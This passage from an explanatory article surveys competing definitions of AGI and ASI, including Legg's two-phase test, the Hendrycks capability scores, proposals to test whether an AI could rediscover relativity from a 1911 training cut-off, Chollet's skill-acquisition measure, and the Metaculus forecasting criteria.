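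Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the framework appeared in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in available tests.

### What does it mean to be 57% of the way to AGI?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a single score, which is easier to report than a profile. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and gives such an AI a score of 100%. The definition covers abilities that well-educated people often have individually, and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. The paper also distinguishes this "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI", which would have the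 specialised knowledge that people use in their jobs.

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping tests when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Each domain is worth ten percentage points. The table shows the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

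| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points. Deduction is worth two, and induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, is worth four. Theory of mind is worth two, and one of its questions is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. Planning a trip that satisfies several conditions is worth one, as is adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. GPT-5 got full marks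 for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. Reasoning therefore contributed 7 (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0) of GPT-5's 57 percentage points, while GPT-4 got no points for reasoning.

GPT-5's 57% is the share of available points it earned. It does not mean that GPT-5 was more capable than 57% of people, or that it could do 57% of what people do. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, so an AI that could not store any new memories could still score 90%.

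Fourati objects to this sort of averaging. To show what an average can hide, he hypothetically raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 and left its other scores unchanged. The change adds three points to the published total but, by his calculation, raises the geometric mean from about 16% to about 54%. His preferred measure averages many kinds of mean, from the harmonic to the arithmetic, and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

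This disagreement affects how we measure progress but not the pass mark. Each of the ten domains contributes at most ten points, so an AI can reach 100% only with full marks in all of them, and every kind of mean then gives 100%. The definition is therefore much stricter than its use of an average suggests, because an AI cannot pass by making up for weakness in one domain with strength in another.

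The test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues may be too strict a measure of what well-educated adults can do. Its sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to a calculus problem. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, so a score of 100% probably describes somebody unusually well-rounded. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Under the Hendrycks scoring, an AI could gain points just by running on better computers.

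In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of GPT-5, which was by then a year old. Todd highly doubted that the later GPT-5.4 would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some important abilities are hard to turn into a test. Legg's second phase is a way to look for those abilities.

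### Legg's different bars

Legg has not always disqualified an AI for a single failure. In a 2023 social media post, he required better than typical performance on "virtually all" of the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He also co-wrote two papers that require only "most" tasks, the one by Morris and colleagues and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks.

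| Source | Who the AI is compared with | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legg on the Google DeepMind podcast | People in general | Pass every test and survive a long search for failures |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Adults with the relevant skill | Reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Today's humans | Reach roughly the median on most cognitive tasks |
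| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | No threshold, but a lag on any of ten faculties rules out human generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Score 100% across ten domains |

Genewein and colleagues say their AGI is the same as Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, but they define it by median performance among today's humans, while Morris and colleagues use the median among people who have the skill. The two standards differ for a skill like translating Finnish, which the median human cannot do at all. The difference matters little for Genewein and colleagues' purpose, because their paper is about what happens after AGI and they say they do not need a precise threshold. They specify today's humans because education and technology keep making people more capable, which would otherwise raise the bar over time.

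An AI could pass either Legg's podcast test or the test for Competent AGI and fail the other, even though Legg's sounds much stricter. Imagine an AI that matches the median professional in law, medicine and engineering and does almost everything else well, but cannot learn a new card game. It fails Legg's test because of the card game. It could still be a Competent AGI, since that level requires only most tasks, unless learning new skills is compulsory. Now imagine an AI that can do every cognitive task that almost any adult can do, including learning card games, but is poor at law, medicine and engineering. It would pass Legg's test, because most people are not lawyers, doctors or engineers either. It would fall short of Competent AGI if professional tasks made up a large enough part of the test.

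The first AI would matter more to employers, while the second is closer to Legg's idea of a machine in a similar category to human minds.

### Does "typical" lower the goalposts?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the typical-human bar in 2023. Legg had written in a post that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass, and that this showed how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that Legg himself had moved the goalposts, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

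Marcus argues mainly that an AGI should be reliable. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better at arithmetic than the average person. We expect it to be right every time. Similarly, Marcus expects an AGI to do what we ask, and to recognise when it can't and decline. He also argues that beating untrained people on tests proves little if the AI has memorised large amounts of relevant material.

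Marcus supported the charge of moving goalposts with his own earlier definition. In 2022 he had described AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He had also offered Elon Musk a bet about when it would arrive, to be tested by five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Ordinary people could do three of these, and the other two required training. According to him, the field generally thought the criteria reasonable, and everyone assumed that AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

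The history does not clearly support Marcus. Morris and colleagues attribute the "typically do" description to Legg and Goertzel, who popularised the term years before Marcus proposed his bet, although Legg co-wrote the paper and so is not an independent source. Gubrud's 1997 definition does support Marcus, since it covered jobs for trained people. Because these earlier definitions differed, there was no single standard for either man to change.

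Marcus also paraphrased Legg's standard as beating the average untrained person on "many tasks", when Legg had written "virtually all", which makes the standard sound much lower than it was. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows how much that word matters. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning. It sounds persuasive because it compares AI with a demanding reference group but requires it to do better on only "many" tasks. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody else had yet repeated the exercise.

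Many of Marcus's own examples would also count as failures under Legg's bar. He pointed out that the AI of 2023 could not reliably summarise a text without inventing things, answer questions about a new film or follow the rules of chess after someone had explained them. People can typically do these things, so failing at any one of them would have disqualified a system under the two-phase test. That test requires far more than beating "Joe Sixpack", as Marcus put it, on a list of exams.

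The calculator argument is stronger as an argument about products than about general intelligence. We can want an AI accountant to be more reliable than a person and still accept that a mind that makes human mistakes is general, since human minds are general and make them. But Marcus is right that meeting the typical bar would not guarantee a useful machine. An AI that made errors as often as a typical person would meet it, and a company that used that AI for a million decisions a day would soon have many errors.

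By 2025 the disagreement had narrowed. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, whose well-educated adult is above the typical person but far below Einstein. His worry that technology companies would use a low bar to "prematurely declare victory" applies whichever kind of adult we choose. Aguilera Briones similarly proposes asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks the results and who may revise it. He thinks a company's interest in the answer makes its definition less independent but doesn't make it wrong. Three of the five tests in the table come from papers by Google DeepMind researchers, and a fourth comes from the company's podcast. In one of those papers, Burnell and colleagues call for independent auditors. Legg's two-phase test would need them too, especially to choose the people who spend months trying to make the AI fail.

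## How would one show that an AI matches the full range of human ability?

An AI could pass Legg's two-phase test without ever having an idea that was new to the world. Most people never have one, so lacking one would not count as failing at something people can typically do. A standard based on human potential would require such ideas, because the full range of human cognition includes general relativity and Mozart's symphonies. Nobody can test an AI on everything the most gifted people have done, so researchers have mostly proposed tests of single feats, usually in physics.

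### Is genius more of the same?

Legg argues for a separate bar because typical ability may not include the recipes for extraordinary work. That reason applies only if extraordinary work requires recipes that ordinary work does not. If Einstein merely had more of the abilities that everybody has, an AI at the typical level would need to improve its existing abilities but would not need new ones.

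Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, took roughly that view. He argued that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, and he worked with Pat Langley and others on BACON, a program that looked for simple mathematical relations in tables of numbers. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, it found Kepler's third law. Critics replied that the programmers had done the hard part by choosing which numbers to put in the table. There is some historical evidence for Simon's view, though. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, which would be surprising if each discovery had required a unique kind of mind.

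In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that large language models cannot invent theories like general relativity because they lack a mechanism for abduction. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy says that if discovery needed only deduction and induction, language models with enough computing power should be able to invent such theories.

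The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that language models can do one kind of abduction, choosing the likeliest explanation from a known set, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. His claim is about explanations that nobody has yet put into words. When Einstein began work on gravity, experiments had confirmed Newton's physics with great precision. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on a hidden planet called Vulcan. An AI that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have proposed an extra planet too. Einstein started instead by imagining a person in free fall, who would not feel gravity. Zahavy concludes that AI will need "world models", learned simulations of the physical world, before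 it can come up with that kind of explanation.

This account leaves out a theoretical reason for Einstein's dissatisfaction. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but according to special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. A system that compared the two theories could have found this contradiction without any new observations. Zahavy claims that language models are "structurally incapable" of finding a new theory of gravity, but his example shows only that a system trained just to predict observations would have had little reason to look for one.

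Legg could still be right about machines even if Simon was right about people. A human brain probably does its ordinary and exceptional thinking in much the same way, with no sharp line between them. An AI may have reached ordinary performance differently, such as by studying millions of examples of other people's work, and that method could fail where there are no examples to learn from. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes an experiment that illustrates this risk. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them but never found the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

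Recent results in mathematics are harder for Zahavy to explain. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, Mullainathan regards this as genuine conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of simply searching through possibilities. He adds that it relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* calls this an enormous milestone but points out that people had already decided the problem was worth solving. Few mathematicians solve a problem of that standing, so AI has probably reached the top of the human range at one kind of mathematical work. These results don't show whether it can choose problems as well as the best mathematicians do.

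### Training an AI on the past

In India in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed testing this more creative kind of science by "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, it would be AGI, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). Reports differ on when and where he proposed the test. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), which relies on news agencies, says it was at the AI summit in New Delhi on 18 February, while Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) says it was in an interview in Bangalore the day before. He may have proposed it on both days, since he had been asking for some time whether an AI could have discovered relativity with the information Einstein had.

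NewsNowGR reports that Elon Musk objected to the test because Einstein was an extreme exception, so an AI that passed would be superintelligent and not merely an AGI. Musk has a point if AGI is defined by what people typically do. But Hassabis uses the term to mean something close to Legg's full AGI, which covers the full range of human ability, including Einstein's.

Passing the test of rediscovering general relativity would not be enough, even by Hassabis's definition. An AI that did so might still write dull music or fail to learn a card game. Hassabis also asks for a new Picasso or Mozart, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. The test is better understood as a sample from the hardest part of the human range.

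Several people have tried to build the historical models that such a test needs. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one only on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of some physical effects that puzzled scientists at the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about gravity, in which a person is in an accelerating lift. Zhang reports that one of the model's answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model did not develop this idea, and it mostly imitated the style of old physics texts without understanding how the effects were related.

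This failure is weak evidence about larger models. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* puts the model's training text at roughly 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while developers of leading modern models use trillions. The developers of another historical model, talkie, collected 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Much of what survives from that time exists only on paper, and computers often misread old print. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that, in the talkie team's experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance achieved with human transcriptions and the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

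Keeping later material out of the training text is also difficult, and a single stray footnote could invalidate an exam about general relativity. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe historical models as "contamination-free by construction", but their own model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a 1925 book has a preface from 1960. The team also used a modern AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers when they trained it to follow instructions, which may also have introduced modern ideas.

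Historical models can still do things they were not trained to do. Levine and colleagues showed theirs some short examples of Python, a programming language that appeared sixty years after its training text ends, and asked it to write new programs. It got some right. They counted a problem as solved if any of a hundred attempts worked, which is generous, but the model could not have memorized the answers.

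A 1911 cut-off would let an AI read about the leap that Zahavy considers the bottleneck. Einstein had his idea about the falling person in 1907 and published the principle behind it soon afterwards, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The AI would still have to take the huge step of working out that gravity is the curvature of space and time. But Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if it started from Einstein's assumptions, and the material available by 1911 includes several of them. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would be a better test, because it would include special relativity but not the idea about the falling person.

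### Why rare feats make poor tests

General relativity is only one discovery, so somebody would need to repeat the exercise with others. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether an AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. But few breakthroughs are as large as general relativity, and even fewer of those have a clear date and enough earlier text to train on.

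With so few cases, the results would be hard to interpret. If an AI made ten out of ten discoveries, testers could be 95% confident only that its underlying success rate was above about 74%, because an AI with a 74% success rate would make all ten about 5% of the time. Failure would be even less informative. If a scientist of Einstein's ability, starting again in the same circumstances, would make each discovery only one time in five, an equally able AI would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

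Only a few physicists worked seriously on a new theory of gravity between 1911 and 1915, and one of them found it, which gives a success rate of perhaps one in five. If everyone who could have worked on it counts as having tried, the rate is closer to one in several thousand. Nobody knows whether one in five is close to right, because nobody can rerun the past. We also study the famous successes far more than the equally talented people who chose a problem that turned out to have no solution. A standard based on what people typically do avoids this difficulty, because testers can give a thousand adults a card game and count how many learn it.

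The time limit also matters when testing whether an AI could discover general relativity. Einstein spent most of the period from 1913 to 1915 defending a version of the theory with the wrong equations, so he would have failed the test if someone had marked his work in 1914.

An AI can make thousands of attempts at finding the right theory. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The examiners could then pick out the right theory because they already know the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which of his ideas to believe. A fair test would therefore let the AI submit only one theory, with its reasons for preferring it to the others.

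Examiners would also have to decide how to grade a good answer that differed from Einstein's. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913 that was consistent with special relativity, and Einstein took it seriously. An AI that came up with Nordström's theory would have done better than almost every physicist of the time, but it would not have rediscovered general relativity.

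In the arts there is no answer to rediscover, so an AI trained on music from before 1780 would have to write something different from Mozart's *Jupiter* symphony and equally good. Listeners could compare its music with Mozart's without knowing which was which, but they might prefer a pleasant imitation to an original piece that sounded strange. Critics have often needed decades to recognise important work.

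Using today's open questions would avoid the leaks and the shortage of old text. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in a 2025 essay that testers could take a very recent discovery that a model cannot know about and see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He thinks science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" more than one who can answer everything. Such a test is closer to real science than an exam, but a new theory can take years to confirm. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, four years after Einstein finished general relativity, and an AI's theory might have to wait as long.

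Showing that an AI has *not* reached the potential bar is much easier. In a search for failures like Legg's, the searchers could use any feat that any person had ever achieved. If some person was clearly better than the AI at even one kind of work, they would need one afternoon instead of two months. A finding that an AI had reached the bar would always be provisional, since it would mean only that nobody had yet thought of a feat the AI couldn't match.

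### Potential as the ability to learn

One response to these difficulties is to test how well an AI learns instead of what it has achieved. Nils Nilsson, another early leader of AI, took this approach in 2005 with his "employment test," which measures progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted engineers to meet it by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do, rather than a special machine for each job. Shanahan's learning-based definition is similar but does not restrict the tasks to paid work.

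François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, gave the idea a mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks. Simply measuring skill is misleading, he argues, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If we leave out the weights he uses to combine different tasks and courses of training, the score for one task has the form

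*skill reached* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

*GD* is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. *P* is the system's priors, the share of the solution it had before it started learning. *E* is its experience, the amount of new and relevant information it received while learning. The overall score is an average across tasks.

For example, two systems might learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2, dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. If the other needs experience of 0.8, the result is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. By Chollet's measure, the first system is three times as intelligent at this task. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest possible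 program, as Legg did in his measure. Testers can only approximate the measure by giving people and AI systems the same unfamiliar problems and counting how much practice each needs.

On such a test, an AI that had every existing skill but could not learn new ones would score lower than one that knew little but learned as readily as a person. Many employers would also prefer the learner. It would be useless at first but might be able to do every job within a few years, while the skilled AI would become less useful every time the work changed.

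Neither system, as it stood, would meet Legg's standard of human potential. The skilled AI could not learn a new trade, which people do all the time. The learner would not yet have done anything exceptional, and might never do so. Universities have taught physics to a great many people, but hardly any have made a discovery like Einstein's. Being able to learn whatever people can learn is therefore a weaker requirement than being able to do whatever people have done, unless someone finds a way to teach exceptional ability.

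It is also unclear whether a learning test should assess the way an AI is built and trained or the finished model. Genewein and colleagues point out that an idealised learning agent should be compared with a language model's design and training method, not with the finished model. Training teaches a model a great deal but requires an enormous amount of text. The finished model can pick up a new task from a few examples but forgets it after the session, which is why, according to heise online, Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain". People have no such division between training and use, and they keep learning throughout their lives.

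### Are people general at all?

If AGI means being able to learn whatever a human can learn, its scope depends on how much humans can learn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that is very little. In December 2025 he said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on social media that LeCun was simply wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

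LeCun had been making this argument for years. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2019 example from LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain, about a million per eye, and inserts a device that scrambles the connections, always in the same way. All the information from the eye would still arrive, but LeCun says the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The visual parts of the brain depend on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. LeCun thinks we do not notice such limits because we cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond us.

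Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is still general because, like a computer, it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As evidence, he noted that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built jumbo jets. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

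LeCun's reply exposes a weakness in Hassabis's argument. If pens, paper and unlimited time are allowed, every adult who can follow instructions is equally general, and so is a cheap laptop. A definition of AGI needs to distinguish between them, so it has to account for efficiency. But LeCun goes too far in concluding that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had already separated "generality", which covers the tasks within human experience, from "universality", which would cover every task that anything in our universe could practically tackle. People can be general in the narrower sense, which is all that either of Legg's thresholds requires.

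Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Some AI programs can estimate a speaker's face from their voice, or work out a password from the sound of typing. He believes that people could never learn to do these things unaided, so people are not general intelligences. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. This follows from his definition, but under that definition "AGI" no longer refers to what Legg introduced the term to describe, machines whose intelligence is general in the way that ours is.

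### Where full AGI ends and superintelligence begins

Legg places ASI far beyond what human cognition can reach, so a system below the potential bar should not yet count as superintelligent. But that bar moves as people become more capable. A good student today can use calculus to solve problems that only Newton and Leibniz could have solved in 1690. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and letting it do the work.

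Genewein and colleagues compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with people who have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. On virtually every kind of task that matters to people, an ASI should reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as an AI whose performance stays practically the same when a large group of humans is added to it. They reject this definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, since people could go on contributing for a long time with the help of AI.

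Full AGI falls somewhere between median human ability and this definition of ASI, and exactly where depends on whose vocabulary one uses. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Legg, one of them, describes a system that matches the best human work in every field as fully human-level. Both descriptions are reasonable, because every task such a system did would be within some person's ability, but no one person could do them all. Forecasters avoid the argument by giving a similar threshold its own name, TED-AI.

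Legg's wording also leaves open whether human cognition includes what people achieve together. About a hundred mathematicians spent decades proving the classification of finite simple groups. The proof fills thousands of pages, and no individual could have produced it. If full AGI has to match only the best individuals, it doesn't have to be capable of such a proof. Counting collective achievements would add that requirement and bring full AGI much closer to ASI.

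Copying could close the rest of the gap quickly. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A group of 20,000 experts working for ten years does 200,000 years of work. If a full AGI ran at ten times human speed, 20,000 copies could do the same amount of work in one year. They might not achieve as much, because identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, while 20,000 people bring different ideas. Some work also can't be sped up, such as an experiment that has to wait for an eclipse. Apart from these limits, the step from full AGI to ASI might depend mainly on how many computers a company could afford and how well the copies worked together.

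## Which weaker milestones do forecasters use, and what do they measure?

Legg's two-phase test would take a team months, and nobody yet knows how to test fairly whether an AI can rediscover general relativity. Forecasters need events that are easier to recognise. On Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances and dates of future events, each question has *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. For AGI, these criteria are usually a few tests or one long exam.

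### Why a stranger has to be able to apply the criteria

A forecast of AGI by 2030 can be judged only if people agree in 2030 on what counts as AGI. Hundreds or thousands of people may answer one Metaculus question, and Metaculus staff may have to settle it decades after it was written. If the criteria just said "as intelligent as a human", every forecaster would be predicting something slightly different, and their combined date would not refer to any particular event. A score of 90% on a named exam avoids this problem because people can check it without having a view on what intelligence is.

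A system might pass a short list of tests and be able to do little else, as Legg warned, or be very capable in general and fail one odd item. If a forecasting question requires every test, the answer is the date when AI passes the last one. If AI passes three tests by 2025 and the fourth in 2029, the answer is 2029, even if the fourth test has little to do with what people mean by AGI. Someone also has to run that test, and a company that could easily teach its model an old video game may see no reason to do so.

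Criteria can also refer to something that later stops existing. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot competition that offered a silver medal to any program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. No program ever won the medal, and the competition stopped after 2019. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous".

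### "Weakly general AI"

The easier of Metaculus's two main AGI questions is about the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass all four tests, which the question describes as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal |
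| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Video game | Learn the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

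A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "the cup would not fit in the box because it was too small", "it" must be the box. Almost any adult can work this out, so it is a fair example of what people typically do. The mathematics test is harder than the question's description suggests. Only about a quarter of students who take the SAT reach the 75th percentile, and most of the others also hope to go to college.

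By February 2026, AI models had passed three of the four tests, according to Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the game.

All three claims are weaker if we apply the criteria strictly. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, but the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were students and paid volunteers. Metaculus's administrators had said they would expect reasonably well-informed judges who were trying to expose the machine. GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande and just under 90% on the original schemas. GPT-4 easily beat the required percentile on the SAT, but a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more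 than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check. Newer models are far stronger, and few people would doubt that they have the common sense and school mathematics these tests were supposed to detect, but someone resolving the question strictly could still decide that none of the three criteria has been met.

People have also been bad at guessing which test would take longest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. By Mollick's count, however, AI passed the conversation test while the game test was still unmet. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 came out. Agent57, a DeepMind program, beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, but it learned from billions of frames of play. The test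 allows 100 hours, which is only about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Because of this limit, the test measures how quickly a system learns rather than just how well it plays, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

### Why it has to be one system

Mollick's three successes belong to three different models, and Agent57 could not hold a conversation. Metaculus requires a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it plays a game. Without this rule, a company could meet the milestone by putting four specialised programs behind one menu, which would not make them any more general.

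Requiring a unified system doesn't guarantee generality, though. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a critique of the question, describes a hypothetical in which an existing language model is trained further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle every test and could talk about what it was doing. But the extra training would probably make it worse at everything unlike the tests.

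Keeping the tests secret until exam day would prevent this, and the second phase of Legg's test does roughly that. But then forecasters would not know what they were predicting. They would have to trust the examiners to choose sensible tasks, and a dispute over that choice could easily turn into one about what AGI is.

### The "first general AI system"

Metaculus's harder question requires abilities that "at least some humans" have, instead of those of a typical graduate.

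| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions that favour the humans |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions, given a suitable robot body |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law |
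| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with its first answer to each |

These tests require very different levels of human ability. An ordinary person can pass the conversation test, and a patient hobbyist can build the car. On the knowledge test, untrained online workers averaged about 35%, and specialists would average an estimated 90% if each answered only in their own field. Probably nobody alive could score 90% across all 57 subjects unaided. This part of the question therefore requires the combined knowledge of many professionals, which is well above the typical bar but still far below the potential bar, because the answers are all in textbooks.

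Metaculus has made the knowledge test easier. An older wording, preserved in a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the 90% average remained, so a system could score zero in five of the 57 subjects and still pass if it were perfect in the rest. However, a perfect virologist might have missed the old 75% minimum because some official answers were wrong. When Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked the questions in 2024, they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined.

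AI has clearly met the knowledge requirement, since OpenAI reported an average of about 92% for its o1 model in 2024. Today's best models can very probably solve the programming problems too, but laboratories have largely stopped publishing APPS scores, so there may be no official result. No one has given a well-known demonstration of the two-hour conversation or the model car, and the question was still open in March 2026. The car is irrelevant to both of Legg's bars, which cover only cognitive abilities, and if it is the last requirement left, the question will measure progress in robotics.

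Manifold's copy of the question can also be settled without a full demonstration, either by a "confident credible statement" from a developer that its system could pass or by a majority vote of the question's creator and two AI experts. These routes make it less likely that the question stays open only because nobody has run all the tests. However, they bring back the judgement that the list of tests was meant to remove, and the developer making the statement may want the publicity.

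Some forecasters worry that even this question is too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the author feeling that the system that meets the criteria is not really AGI. Only seven people traded, so the market is more useful as a record of the complaint than as a forecast. The author worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might satisfy every criterion. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, used an intermediate question about advanced AI that included only some of the harder question's criteria, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

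### One long conversation, or one hard exam

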